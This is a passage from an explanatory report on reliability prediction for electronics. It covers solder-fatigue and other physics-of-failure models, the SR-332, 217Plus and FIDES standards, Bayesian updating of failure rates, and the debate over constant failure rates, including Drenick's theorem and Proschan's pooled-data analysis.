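| Quantity | Test | Use | Term in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
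| Temperature swing | 100 °C | 40 °C | (100/40)^1.9 = 5.70 |
| Cycles a day | 48 | 2 | (2/48)^(1/3) = 0.347 |
| Peak temperature | 373 K | 333 K | exp[1414(1/333 − 1/373)] = 1.58 |
| **Acceleration factor** | | | **3.1** |

A joint that survives 1,000 test cycles should therefore survive about 3,100 cycles in use. The test takes three weeks, and the same damage in service takes 4.3 years. The ratio of service to test is about 3.1 in cycles but 75 in calendar time, because the test also runs 24 times as many cycles a day. Readers of a test report need to know which ratio it uses.

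The frequency term is less than 1 because a slow cycle does more damage than a fast one. Solder under stress creeps, or deforms slowly and permanently, and a product that spends hours at each temperature gives it more time to creep than a half-hour test cycle does. Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, prints the formula with a frequency exponent of minus one third. That version gives a factor of 26 and predicts a life of more than 35 years for the same joint. Chip Scale Review (2020) uses the same ratio of operating frequency to test frequency, but without the minus sign. An engineer who knows about creep could spot the mistake without a second source, since the minus sign would mean that slow cycles do less damage. A wrong value in a handbook's table of environment factors would be harder to detect because there is no physical argument to check it against.

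Engineers also need to check that the constants suit the solder. Accendo Reliability describes them as values for eutectic tin-lead, the tin-lead alloy with the lowest melting point, but Libot and Milesi (2025), in *A New Efficient Thermomechanical Reliability Model for Lead-Free Solder Joints*, write that the model was first developed for solders with a high lead content. Engineers were therefore probably using one alloy's constants for another before lead-free solder arrived.

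European legislation then restricted lead in electronics, and an alloy of 96.5% tin, 3% silver and 0.5% copper, known as SAC305, became one of the most common replacements. It contains hard particles of a silver-tin compound that obstruct the internal movements that let the metal creep, so it responds differently from tin-lead to temperature and time. Lead-free joints tend to fail sooner than tin-lead ones in severe cycles, but last as long or longer in mild cycles. This suggests their life depends more steeply on the temperature swing. If the exponent in the worked case were 2.5 instead of 1.9, the acceleration factor would rise from 3.1 to 5.4, and an engineer who used the old constants would underestimate the life in service by more than 40%.

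Several groups have fitted new constants for SAC305. Libot and Milesi, citing a review of this work, warn that the results depend on the packages, boards and test cycles behind each fit, and they advise against applying them to other assemblies. But Accendo Reliability mentions a paper suggesting that the old tin-lead values also work for lead-free solder. Both the new constants and the old values could be right for the assemblies tested. A three-term formula leaves out joint shape and board stiffness, and the fitted constants absorb the effects of whatever it omits.

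Libot and Milesi therefore went back to calculating the strain. They soldered ceramic chip carriers, bare-silicon packages and resistors to boards of different thickness and construction. They cycled 16 specimens of each combination through five temperature profiles, the harshest of which ran from −55 to 125 °C with two hours at each extreme. They counted a joint as failed when the electrical resistance had risen by 20% for five readings in a row. They also measured the stiffness and expansion of the board materials and the strength and creep of the solder. From these measurements they calculated the strain at the narrowest section of the most heavily loaded joint.

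They fitted their model to 83 median lifetimes and then checked it on 23 others from different boards, packages and temperature cycles. All 23 fell within a factor of two of the prediction. In the fitted curve, life varies with about the inverse 2.4 power of the strain. A joint 10% shorter than intended would have about 11% more strain and so lose about a fifth of its life. The third step is meant to capture small differences like this between joints.

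A factor of two is a good result for fatigue, where even identical specimens differ widely, and the check on separate data makes it more convincing. But the comparison was with other laboratory tests under known temperature cycles, so it is weak evidence of accuracy in service, where the cycles are irregular and often unknown. Libot and Milesi work for a company, Hooke Electronics, and plan to put the model into software for designers.

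The median life is also a poor guide for equipment that must not fail. Libot and Milesi point out that aircraft makers may need to know the number of cycles at which 5% or even 1% of joints have failed. If the lives follow a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 5, the first 1% of joints fail by 43% of the median life. If the median for the joint in the worked case is 4.3 years, the first 1% would fail within 1.8 years.

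### Gate-oxide breakdown and corrosion

A transistor's gate is separated from the silicon below it by a very thin layer of oxide. The voltage across this insulator gradually creates defects in it, and when enough of them line up to form a path from one side to the other, current rushes through and destroys the transistor. One common model for the time to breakdown is

t = A exp(−γE) exp(E_a/k_BT)

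where E is the electric field (the voltage divided by the thickness of the oxide), and A and γ are fitted constants. Each equal increase in the field divides the life by the same factor. A thinner oxide at the same voltage has a stronger field and so a shorter life. In a rival model the life depends on the exponential of 1/E instead. The two are hard to tell apart at the strong fields used in tests, but they give different lives at the weaker fields of normal use.

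Humidity-driven corrosion occurs when moisture seeps through a plastic package and, together with impurities and a voltage, dissolves the metal inside. Engineers usually model it with an equation named after D. Stewart Peck:

t = A (RH)^(−n) exp(E_a/k_BT)

RH is the relative humidity. With n = 3, a typical value, a part kept at 85% humidity lasts about a tenth as long as one kept at the same temperature and 40% humidity.

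Both equations need an activation energy, and published values differ. *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications* lists figures from 0.3 to 0.9 electronvolts for metal corrosion and from 0.3 to 2 for gradual oxide breakdown. The paper, which has three CALCE engineers among its authors, uses the spread as an argument against handbooks, whose temperature factors are very sensitive to this number. The argument also applies to physics of failure, because converting a life measured in a hot test to a life in normal use depends heavily on the activation energy. Part of the spread may come from real differences between metals or oxides, in which case an engineer has to measure the energy for the material at hand.

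### The case for the method

Proponents of physics of failure argue mainly that it helps designers improve a product. When a handbook predicts a failure rate that is too high for the customer, the designer has a list of factors to reduce, and the cheapest to reduce may have little to do with how the product fails. A physics-of-failure analysis gives a failure site, a mechanism and an expected time to failure. For the solder joint, the equations show the possible remedies: a smaller package, a taller joint, a board that expands less, or better control of the temperature swing. The engineer can calculate how much each would help before building a prototype.

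Electronics Cooling describes a failure that Westinghouse engineers found in a batch of radio-frequency amplifiers. X-ray inspection confirmed that a wire's insulation had rubbed against the package during temperature cycles and worn away, causing a short circuit. Every amplifier built that way was at risk, so spares of the same design would not have helped, but a design change or an inspection could. However, the engineers discovered the cause from failed units, so the case supports failure analysis more directly than it supports prediction. To predict the failure, someone would have had to think of the rubbing wire in advance.

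Michael Cushing and colleagues set out the most detailed comparison in 1993, which Peter and colleagues reprint. Cushing and colleagues argue that MIL-HDBK-217 gives a designer no insight into the causes of failure, or control over them, because its models leave out cause-and-effect relationships. They also object that it encourages screening tests without regard to the failure mechanism. A model of the mechanism can help an engineer decide what counts as a defect and whether a given test would reveal it, whereas the handbook's quality factor gives credit for the tests themselves. Their complaint that the handbook's models do not take temperature changes as an input is somewhat unfair to the current edition, because they made it before Notice 2 added a model for surface-mounted solder joints.

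The proponents' second major argument is that physics of failure can be applied to new technology. By Cushing's estimate, a new type of device had no handbook model for its first five to eight years. But new devices can fail through mechanisms that are already understood. Electromigration, for example, can break a line in a new chip, and the constants in its model are known if the metal and the manufacturing process are known. From 1991 Abhijit Dasgupta, Michael Pecht and others published a series of tutorials in *IEEE Transactions on Reliability* that explained models for individual mechanisms, so that engineers could apply them to their own designs. *Electronics Cooling* compares this approach with civil engineering. Because a bridge is usually the only one of its kind, its designers cannot wait for a table of bridge failures, so they calculate loads and strengths instead.

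That comparison is reasonable for overloads and well-studied metals, but bridge designers also use large safety margins, so they do not need to predict when a bridge will fail. An electronics designer can do the same. If the calculated median life of a joint is 80 years and the product needs to last ten, a factor-of-two error makes little difference to the decision. Physics of failure is most convincing when the engineer needs to know only that a mechanism will not matter during the product's life, and less so for ordering spares, which requires a more accurate estimate.

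The same group also appeals to standards and to general practice. A standard from the IEEE, the international engineers' association, lists what a credible reliability prediction should disclose. *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications* reproduces the standard's scoring, in which models of stress and damage meet ten of eleven criteria outright and can be made to meet the other, while MIL-HDBK-217 meets one. In a related table, Peter and colleagues also credit the handbook with stating its sources and assumptions. Several of the criteria concern whether a method identifies failure modes, mechanisms and materials, which a handbook was never designed to do, and none concerns whether its predictions came true. Electronics Cooling adds that Japan, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and many leading American companies had abandoned the handbook methods, but it gives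 no figures, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the 2008 survey, in which 80% of respondents still used MIL-HDBK-217.

### Objections and replies

Suppliers often withhold the information the method needs. To apply Black's equation, an engineer must know the current density in a chip's metal lines and which metal they are made of. Cushing and colleagues reply that such data are available from the design and manufacturing processes of leading electronics companies. The company that makes the chip does have these data, but its customers have much less access to them, and the developers of MIL-HDBK-217 had already found that manufacturers would not release process data. Libot and Milesi faced a milder form of the problem in 2025. They deliberately chose test components made of a single material with well-known properties. For a more complex package, with a silicon chip on its own small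 circuit board inside a plastic case, they warn that an engineer may have to measure the properties because the manufacturer's data are hard to obtain.

An equipment maker does not need to analyse everything itself. It controls the board, the solder joints and the temperature of the enclosure, and can analyse those without the chip maker's help. The chip maker can analyse electromigration and oxide breakdown and tell the equipment maker which conditions are safe. But the equipment maker then has to trust that result, whereas a reviewer can recalculate a handbook prediction line by line.

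Unknown loads are a separate problem for physics of failure. Peter and colleagues concede that the method's weaknesses come mostly from ignorance of the exact conditions of use and from the randomness of the damage itself, but they expect sensors to help. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA and the Naval Air Systems Command funded a test of this idea on an H-60 helicopter gear in which engineers had deliberately started a crack. *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications* reports that feeding measurements from the system into the physical models improved the estimate of the system's condition. This is useful for maintenance, but it cannot help a buyer who has only drawings, because sensors can supply readings only once the equipment exists. Peter and colleagues themselves say that this kind of monitoring assesses reliability rather than predicting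 it.

Critics also doubt that engineers can combine the results for many mechanisms into one figure for a whole product. If the mechanisms are independent, engineers can multiply their survival probabilities, as Lusser did for parts. For one joint under several kinds of cycle, they commonly use the Palmgren-Miner rule, which adds up the fractions of life that the cycles consume. The joint in the worked case loses 23% of its life each year to ordinary cycles. If it also goes through 50 severe cycles a year, and 500 of these alone would break it, it loses another 10% a year and lasts about three years instead of 4.3.

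The rule does not account for the order of the cycles or for interaction between different loads, such as vibration extending a crack started by temperature cycles. Peter and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of handling several mechanisms that compete in a complex system, and of handling one mechanism under several stresses, but say that recognised methods exist and research continues. This remains a serious limitation for a board with thousands of sites. A handbook total avoids the difficulty only by assuming that failures are independent and their rates constant.

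A harder objection is that an analysis covers only the failure mechanisms that someone has listed. The change to lead-free solder shows how such a list can become incomplete. CALCE (2010), in a presentation on safety-critical and mission-critical equipment, named four failure mechanisms that came with the new materials: tin whiskers (fine metal hairs that can cause short circuits), cratering of the board beneath its copper pads, creeping corrosion and fragility when dropped. An engineer who had updated only the constants for solder fatigue would have missed all four. The claim that the method covers new devices therefore holds only when those devices fail by mechanisms already on the list.

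Critics of handbooks rarely mention one advantage of failure rates based on field data, which is that they include every recorded cause of failure, even causes that nobody understood. This advantage disappears when the technology changes, because the old records contain no failures from the new materials. Proponents of physics of failure can reply that they learn of a new mechanism when a laboratory cuts open the first few failed units, and can then add a model for it. Until then, their predictions will be too optimistic by an amount that the method cannot be used to calculate.

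The last objection is that many of the models' constants come from fits to data, as the handbook's factors do, despite the claim in Cushing's comparison that the models rest on first principles. Black's exponent became an adjustable parameter within a few years, and even Libot and Milesi's detailed strain model needed 83 measured lifetimes to set the constants of its fatigue curve. Peter and colleagues accept that the results contain errors and recommend calibrating the models with accelerated tests.

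The two methods still differ in what they fit. Libot and Milesi fitted one mechanism in one alloy under controlled conditions, while MIL-HDBK-217 fits a single rate to failures with many causes from many kinds of equipment. A physical model also limits how its results can change with temperature, current or size, and engineers can test those limits separately, as Black did with aluminium stripes. When manufacturers changed the solder, laboratories could start measuring new constants as soon as they had joints to test, but updating a handbook would have meant waiting for the new joints to fail in service.

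## Successor standards that combine the two methods

From the 1980s onward, several groups tried to address critics' objections to MIL-HDBK-217 while keeping its most useful product, a single failure rate for a whole system. They added test results, separate models for different kinds of damage and assessments of how well a company designs and builds its products. The table lists the three best-known methods that resulted.

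| Standard | Who developed it | Latest edition | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telcordia SR-332 | Bell Communications Research (Bellcore), for telephone equipment | Issue 4, 2016 | Laboratory and field data |
| 217Plus | Reliability Information Analysis Center, with Defense Department funding | 2015, Notice 1 | Separate rates for separate stresses; grades for the company |
| FIDES | Eight French companies, under the Ministry of Defence | 2022, Edition A | Phases of a product's life; an audit of the manufacturer |

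The editions come from *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic (EEE)* (Kosinski, Schow and colleagues, 2024), a guide by engineers from the Aerospace Corporation, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin. A reseller's entry for Telcordia's *Reliability Prediction Procedure for Electronic Equipment* (2013) also lists Issue 4 as current but dates it three years earlier than the guide does. The later date is probably right, since *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications* gives it too. The FIDES download page offers no guide newer than the 2022 edition.

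### Adding test and field data to a handbook rate

SR-332 adapts the handbook's formulas to telephone equipment. *Telcordia SR-332*, a description by the software vendor Isograph, lists three methods. Method I is a parts count, Method II combines the parts count with laboratory tests, and Method III combines it with field data. Peter and colleagues describe the combination as Bayesian: the engineer starts with the handbook rate and moves it closer to the observed rate when there are more data.

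For a constant failure rate, the usual Bayesian calculation treats the handbook rate as if it came from an earlier record of a failures in b device-hours. If the new data contain n failures in T device-hours, the updated rate is

λ = (a + n)/(b + T)

This is a weighted average of the handbook rate a/b and the observed rate n/T, with a weight of b/(b + T) on the handbook rate. Suppose that a chip has a handbook rate of 100 FIT and the engineer gives this figure the weight of two failures in 20 million hours. The manufacturer has run 300 chips at 125 °C for 1,000 hours without a failure. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, which manufacturers often assume, each test hour counts as 78 hours at 55 °C, so the test adds 23 million hours. A customer also has 50,000 of the chips in their second year of service, with 30 failures in 438 million hours.

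| Evidence | Updated rate | Upper 90% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook rate alone | 100 FIT | 194 FIT |
| Handbook rate and laboratory test | 46 FIT | 90 FIT |
| Handbook rate and field data | 70 FIT | 86 FIT |

The true failure rate has a 90% chance of being no higher than the upper limit, and SR-332 predictions use a limit of this kind. The laboratory test gives the lowest estimate, but its upper limit is slightly higher than the field data's because the test contains far fewer hours. The estimate also depends on the assumed activation energy. At 0.5 electronvolts, each test hour would count as only 22 hours, and the updated rate would be 75 FIT. With the field data, the handbook rate has a weight of just 4%, so an error in it has little effect. But a new chip has no field data, so its prediction still depends mainly on the handbook and laboratory tests.

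Kosinski and colleagues go further and recommend a handbook only when better data are missing. They prefer failure records from equipment in orbit, then life tests on the ground. They warn about manufacturers' published failure rates. Some manufacturers report only the last five years of data, which hides early failures, and some may have calculated their rates from MIL-HDBK-217. An engineer who used such a rate to update a handbook rate would be counting the handbook's data twice.

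SR-332 also allows the failure rate to vary early in a part's life. It has a table of first-year multipliers, which PTC's *Calculation Method Terms* defines as the failure rate in the first year divided by the steady rate afterwards. At 70 FIT, the customer's 50,000 chips would have about 31 failures in an ordinary year. With a multiplier of 2.5, they would have about 77 in the first year, which matters to a company that offers a one-year warranty. The multiplier depends on how long the manufacturer ran the part, the board and the system before delivery, because this burn-in makes some weak units fail in the factory. After the first year, the predicted rate stays constant indefinitely.

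### Separate rates for separate stresses

217Plus grew out of a 1996 model for chips in plastic packages and a study for the Air Force's Rome Laboratory that ended in 1998. The Reliability Analysis Center, the Defense Department's information centre for the field, first sold the method as a program called PRISM, but did not publish all of its formulas. The centre's successor published them in 2006 as 217Plus. David Nicholls, who worked there, describes the method in *New Reliability Prediction Methodology Incorporates Field and Test Experience* (Nicholls, 2007), which was not peer reviewed.

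Nicholls objects to multiplying factors together because the result becomes unrealistic when all of them are at their highest or lowest values. He also describes a fault in the regression behind MIL-HDBK-217. The analysts treated part quality and environment as independent, but military buyers put the best parts in the harshest places and commercial parts went into offices. The data therefore could not show how much each factor contributed. In 217Plus, the rate for a part is instead a sum:

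λ_p = λ_o π_o + λ_e π_e + λ_c π_c + λ_i + λ_sj π_sj

The terms cover stresses during operation (o), environmental stresses, which continue when the power is off (e), power and temperature cycles (c), induced damage such as static discharge (i), and solder joints (sj). Each π adjusts only its own term. Suppose a part has a rate of 10 FIT, of which cycling contributes 3 and solder joints 1. If a customer switches the equipment on and off so often that both terms double, the total rises to 14 FIT. In a purely multiplicative formula, a factor of two would have raised it to 20. (The chip formula in 217F was already partly additive.)

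The separate terms matter most for equipment in storage. Engineers used to estimate its failure rate by multiplying the operating rate by 0.1 or 0.03. According to Peter and colleagues, the 0.03 figure came from an unpublished study of 23 failures in satellite clocks. 217Plus instead gives failures per million calendar hours, so a missile's predicted risk of failure grows while it sits in a depot. In PRISM, most of that risk came from assumed daily or seasonal temperature swings, which a depot manager could measure and reduce.

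### Grading the company

The second addition in PRISM and 217Plus is a set of process grades. An assessor grades the company on seven possible sources of failure: design, manufacturing, parts quality, systems management, induced damage, wear-out and faults that technicians cannot reproduce. Each grade becomes a multiplier, and the seven multipliers add up to 1.0 for a company with typical commercial practices. The engineer multiplies the total of the part failure rates by the sum of the company's multipliers. The grades account for failures that a parts list leaves out, since parts cause only a minority of failures in modern systems.

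The grades strongly affect the predicted failure rate. For a digital circuit card at 70 °C in a controlled room, Nicholls calculated 4.89 failures per million operating hours with typical grades, 0.30 with the best and 19.65 with the worst. The same card can thus have an MTBF of 51,000 hours or 3.3 million hours, depending only on who makes it. Moving the card to a fixed ground installation raises the rate for typical grades by 24%, but more than quadruples the rate predicted by 217F.

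A 66-fold range needs strong evidence, but the grades are hard to test. Kosinski and colleagues point out that the grades are correlated with one another and that the data may be too few to separate their effects. For example, a company that designs carefully probably also manufactures carefully. Nicholls found much the same problem in the old quality and environment factors. A contractor that grades itself is also tempted to grade too favorably, just as it is tempted to assume a better quality level in a MIL-HDBK-217 prediction, but here the reviewer has no purchase order or data sheet to check the claim against.

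Field data from a company's older product provide a firmer basis for predicting a new product's failure rate. 217Plus allows engineers to use these data when the two products have similar technology, design and manufacturing. Suppose the predicted rate for last year's card was 5 failures per million hours, but the rate in the field was 8. If the prediction for its replacement is 4, an engineer can multiply it by 8/5 to get 6.4. Any error that changes both predictions by the same factor cancels out, including an error in the process grades. 217Plus also allows a Bayesian update using test and field data from the new product.

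Nicholls cites three company studies in support of PRISM, but the update exaggerates its accuracy in two of them. TRW Automotive found a very strong correlation with six months of warranty data, but its engineers had already fed those data into the prediction. Raytheon found a discrepancy below 0.6% for three military units, also after the update. Raytheon's predictions before the update are a more useful test. They were within 3% of the observed rate for two units and 18% off for the third, which is impressive but covers only three units from one company. Northrop Grumman's engineers found that the default settings overestimated the life of three circuit cards, and the predictions improved when they entered more realistic operating conditions.

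### Adding up the phases of a product's life

The French defence procurement agency wanted its own guide because the correction factors that French companies applied to 217F were working less and less well (DGA, 2016). It also considered PRISM and 217Plus unsuited to rugged environments and complicated patterns of use. The study began in 2001, and the eight companies were Airbus France, Eurocopter, GIAT Industries, MBDA France and four Thales companies. The first FIDES guide appeared in 2004.

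FIDES describes its method as physics of failure supported by test data and field returns. The engineer first divides the product's life into phases, such as parked, taxiing and in flight, and writes down the temperature, humidity, vibration and other conditions in each. For each phase, a formula adds contributions from these stresses and allows for accidental overloads. If phase i lasts t_i hours out of a total of T and has a rate r_i, then

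λ_physical = Σ (t_i/T) r_i

and the predicted rate is

λ = λ_physical × Π_PM × Π_process

where Π_PM reflects how well the supplier makes the part and Π_process how well the company develops, builds and supports the product. The table shows the first step for an imaginary part in an aircraft.

| Phase | Hours a year | Rate in the phase | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, power off | 7,000 | 2 FIT | 1.6 FIT |
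| Powered on the ground | 260 | 10 FIT | 0.3 FIT |
| In flight | 1,500 | 30 FIT | 5.1 FIT |
| **Total** | **8,760** | | **7.0 FIT** |

Flight takes up 17% of the year and contributes 73% of the rate, so a designer would look for improvements there. With Π_PM at 1.2 and Π_process at 3, the prediction is 25 FIT. If an audit lowered the process factor to 1.5, the prediction would fall to 13 FIT. The guide includes a procedure for that audit, which is meant to measure a company's ability to build reliable systems and set the factor. The audit is also meant to identify what the company should improve, so it has a use even if the factor is wrong.

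The 2022 edition of FIDES removed the assumption that the phases add up to one year of 8,760 hours, revised the process factor and added new categories of chip package. Kosinski and colleagues consider the guide hard to use early in a design because it requires so much knowledge of a part's technology, manufacture and use. A website administrator, tourtelier_d (2023), first expected calculation software for the new edition by the end of 2024, and later by the end of 2025 (*FIDES 2022 French Guide Release And now English (19/07/2023)*). Until then, the free program covered only the 2009 edition.

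### What a prediction should disclose

IEEE 1413 is the disclosure standard that advocates of physics of failure cite in support of their method. It covers hardware predictions and does not prescribe a method. Its companion, IEEE 1413.1, is a guide to choosing among methods. Peter and colleagues cite the 2010 versions of both and use their criteria to compare five methods. The table shows where the methods differ on these criteria.

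| Question | 217F | SR-332 | PRISM | 217Plus | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies sources of uncertainty? | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives confidence levels? | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Identifies failure modes and mechanisms? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Accounts for materials and geometry? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Accounts for conditions over the whole life cycle? | No | In normal use | No | No | Yes |
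| Allows the user's own data? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the five standards provides both failure mechanisms and confidence levels. FIDES identifies what is likely to break, which matters more for changing a design, while SR-332 and 217Plus quantify the uncertainty in the predicted failure rate, which matters more for ordering spares.

Some of the answers are debatable. Peter and colleagues give 217Plus a "no" for life-cycle conditions, although they write elsewhere in the same appendix that its models account for the environment and the pattern of operation. The reason may be that the criterion also covers packaging, handling and transport. They count FIDES among the constant-rate methods, but they list its distribution as "phase contributions", while every other method in the comparison has "exponential". The failure rate in FIDES can differ between phases, but it does not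 rise within a phase as the part ages.

### A constant rate for solder fatigue

Peter, Das and Pecht reject the successors to MIL-HDBK-217 as well as the handbook itself. Their clearest example is the solder term in PRISM, which assigns solder joints a constant failure rate although fatigue is a wear-out process. The term ignores the solder alloy and the board material. It also treats solder failures and temperature cycling as separate contributions, although the cycling causes the joints to crack. The three engineers doubt that Bayesian updating can fix these problems, because a single updated rate still cannot reflect differences in field conditions.

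Defenders can reply that a planner needs the number of failures over a fixed period, and a constant rate can give that number even when the hazard rate is rising. Suppose 1,000 boards have solder joints that wear out with a Weibull shape parameter of 5 and a median life of 12 years. About nine boards fail in the first five years. A constant rate of 200 FIT gives the same total, but it spreads the failures evenly over the five years, when most of them come in the fifth. If the owner scraps the product after five years, the constant rate is good enough for ordering spares.

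If the owner keeps the boards for ten years, the same rate predicts 17 failures, but the true number is 243. Five years of field data would have given little warning, because updating the prediction with them would have confirmed the 200 FIT rate. Better data can make the average rate more accurate for the ages already observed, but they cannot show when wear-out will begin unless the model allows the rate to change over time.

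Kosinski and colleagues accept this limit. They state that the prediction tools do not model wear-out, and they assume that the equipment will be taken out of service before wear-out starts. In their experience, this assumption has been safe for electronic parts even on 15-year satellite missions, but they advise checking parts made with new technology. Like the Defense Department, they do not expect a prediction to match the true reliability. An engineer who follows their advice would use the physical models from the previous section to check that solder joints and chips outlast the mission, and a constant rate for the remaining failures.

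*Embedded Readout Electronics R&D for the Large PMTs in the JUNO Experiment* (Bellato, Bergnoli and colleagues, 2020) uses such a rate for the electronics of the JUNO neutrino detector, which sit under water, where nobody can repair them. It assumes that the rate is constant after screening for early failures. Part rates come from manufacturers or from 217F, and FIDES covers board assembly, where the manufacturer's quality and the number of solder joints affect the result. The estimates for the underwater units and cables add up to 227 FIT, against a target of 95. Over six years that would mean about 240 dead channels out of 20,000, compared with the 100 the team could accept. The breakdown also shows where reductions would matter most. Capacitors dominate the rate in two of the units, and a single coil dominates it in a third, though the team could find no better replacement for the coil.

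## Whether electronic parts fail at a constant rate

The JUNO team assumed that the hazard rate of its electronics would stay constant once screening had removed the weak units, and nearly every handbook total depends on the same assumption. If a system needs all its parts and they fail independently, its hazard rate at any age is the sum of the parts' hazard rates at that age. Engineers could therefore add hazard rates that change with age, but they would need a different total for every age. With constant rates, one total applies at all ages.

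Engineers who use physics of failure object that the hazard rate from each failure mechanism changes with age in its own way. The rate from fatigue rises, while the rate from manufacturing defects falls as the defective units fail. The sum of several such rates may be constant for a while, but there is no physical reason for it to stay constant.

### Why engineers adopted the assumption

Peter and colleagues trace the use of the exponential distribution in reliability to the early 1950s and cite a 1954 paper by Epstein and Sobel, which reviewed its first applications in insurance studies of mortality. The distribution was attractive mainly because it kept the arithmetic simple. PTC's *Constant Failure Rate* explains that a single number describes the whole distribution and that most published failure data come in that form. PTC also concedes that engineers can calculate and combine reliabilities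 without assuming a constant failure rate. Lusser's product rule works for survival curves of any shape, but the engineer then needs the whole curve for every part.

Failure records seldom show how the failure rate changes over time. A record of 12 failures in three million hours gives an average rate of four per million hours, but it does not show whether the failures came early or late. Collins and Huzurbazar, in *Revisiting Drenick's failure law of complex equipment*, point out that when an analyst knows only the mean life, the exponential distribution assumes the least beyond that mean. This argument makes the distribution a reasonable default, but it is not evidence of how parts fail.

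There was also a physical argument for assuming a constant failure rate, which *Renewal Model of Reliability for Series Systems* gives as one of the two usual reasons. Electronic parts supposedly do not wear out and fail only when a random shock strikes them. If shocks arrive at a steady average rate and each has the same chance of destroying the part, an old part that still works is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one.

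Radiation is a good example of such a shock, and also of the argument's limits. *Radiation Risks and Mitigation in Electronic Systems* (Todd and Uznanski, 2016) describes what happens to electronics near the particle beams at CERN. Each particle that passes through a chip has a certain probability of flipping a stored bit or causing a short circuit that burns out the chip. In a steady stream of particles, the hazard rate from these events is constant. But the radiation also leaves charge trapped in the chip's oxide layers. This charge builds up over the years, shifts the voltages at which transistors switch, and eventually leaves some of them permanently on or off, so the hazard rate from this damage rises over time.

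### Drenick's theorem

The best theoretical defence of the constant rate came from R. F. Drenick in 1960, and it allows every part to wear out. Drenick considered a system that fails whenever any of its parts fails. Collins and Huzurbazar, who are statisticians at Los Alamos, set out the conditions:

- The parts fail independently of one another.
- A technician immediately replaces each failed part with a new one, or repairs it so well that it is as good as new.
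- The system has run long enough to reach equilibrium, so that its parts are of many different ages.
- No single part accounts for more than a negligible share of the failures.
- Failures immediately after installation are not too common. (All the life distributions in common use meet this condition.)

Let Λ be the sum of the reciprocals of the parts' mean lives. As the number of parts grows, the probability that the system runs for time t without failing approaches e^(−Λt), almost regardless of how the parts' hazard rates change with age.

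A system of many parts can fail at a nearly constant rate even if its parts do not, because each part causes only a small share of the failures. When a part fails in a system of 1,000, its replacement is new, but the other 999 are as old as they were a moment before. Knowing the time since the last failure therefore barely helps predict the next one. Telephone engineers had already found the same effect in calls. Thousands of subscribers together produce calls at random, even though each calls seldom and in their own pattern, and Palm published a proof of this in 1943.

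Collins and Huzurbazar simulated systems with limited numbers of parts. When the parts' lives followed gamma distributions, the times between system failures were close to exponential with only ten parts, but a mixture of different distributions needed more parts. They also simulated 1,000 identical lengths of pipe, as in a nuclear power plant, and found an exponential distribution plausible. They chose the parts' lives in the first two simulations to meet Drenick's conditions, so the results show roughly how many parts the theorem needs when those conditions hold, but not whether real equipment meets them.

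Equilibrium is the hardest condition to meet. As early as 1953, *Failure of Complex Equipment* distinguished a system whose parts are all new from one that has run for a long time with replacements. In equilibrium, a system of 1,000 parts, each with a mean life of ten years and a Weibull shape parameter of 3, would have 100 failures a year. If all its parts were new, it would have fewer than one failure in its first year, about 41 in its fifth, and about 115 in its tenth, because many of the original parts would wear out at about the same time. Most owners would scrap electronics before the failure rate settled. *Renewal Model of Reliability for Series Systems* likewise objects that much equipment does not last long enough to reach the steady state. The US Air Force nevertheless assumed a constant overall rate even for newly acquired components. In *A Description of Expected Failure Rates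 of Newly Acquired Components*, Erickson and Hammond simulated the early period to see how far off this assumption was.

The theorem also does not cover equipment that nobody repairs, such as a satellite or JUNO's underwater units. If 1,000 identical parts with Weibull-distributed lifetimes all start new, the probability that none has failed by age t is exp[−1000(t/η)^β]. This is another Weibull distribution with the same β, so if the parts wear out, the system's hazard rate rises with age in the same proportion however many parts it has. Drenick also proved a version for the time to first failure, under somewhat different conditions. Imperfect repair is another difficulty, because a worn part that is made to work again without being renewed is as likely to fail as before. Collins and Huzurbazar list the effect of such repairs among the open questions. A bad batch of parts or an overheated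 room violates the condition that parts fail independently, although later work showed that the result can still hold with some dependence.

Even where the theorem applies, it does not justify the handbook's rates. Drenick's λᵢ is one divided by the part's mean life, with wear-out failures included. A handbook rate is the number of failures per hour in whatever years of service the compilers had records for. In the example above, first-year records would give a rate about 140 times lower than λᵢ. The two rates agree only if the part's own hazard rate is constant or the records come from equipment in equilibrium.

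### Falling rates in pooled data

Pooled failure data can seem to show a changing hazard rate even when every unit's rate is constant. The standard demonstration is Proschan's *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, republished in 2000), which analysed the times between failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of Boeing 720 jets. The pooled times seemed to show a falling hazard rate, as if a system became more dependable the longer it ran after a repair. When Proschan analysed each aircraft separately, he found exponential distributions with a different rate for each aircraft.

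The arithmetic is easy to follow with two groups. Suppose that half the units have a hazard rate of 0.001 failures per hour and the other half 0.0001, and that nobody can tell them apart. The pooled hazard rate is the average over the units that still work:

h(t) = (0.001e^(−0.001t) + 0.0001e^(−0.0001t)) / (e^(−0.001t) + e^(−0.0001t))

| Age in hours | Weak units among the survivors | Pooled hazard rate per hour |
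|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.00055 |
| 1,000 | 29% | 0.00036 |
| 3,000 | 6% | 0.00016 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 0.00011 |

No unit has improved. The weak ones fail first, so the survivors are increasingly the good ones.

An airline should leave its air conditioners alone if each one becomes more dependable with running time, but if some aircraft simply have worse ones, it should find and fix those. Telling the two explanations apart takes a lot of data per unit. *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis* (Lindqvist, 2006) reproduces intervals from the fleet in which one aircraft averaged 82 hours between failures and another averaged 142 hours up to its major overhaul. These averages come from only six and 13 intervals, respectively, so chance alone could produce a gap of that size. Proschan drew his conclusion from the fleet as a whole.

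Pooling can also hide wear-out. If each unit's hazard rate rises while the weak units fail and leave the population, the two effects can partly cancel and make the pooled rate look flat. Handbook compilers combined records from many manufacturers and users, so a flat rate in their data would not have shown that any one part had a constant hazard rate.

### The bathtub curve and its critics

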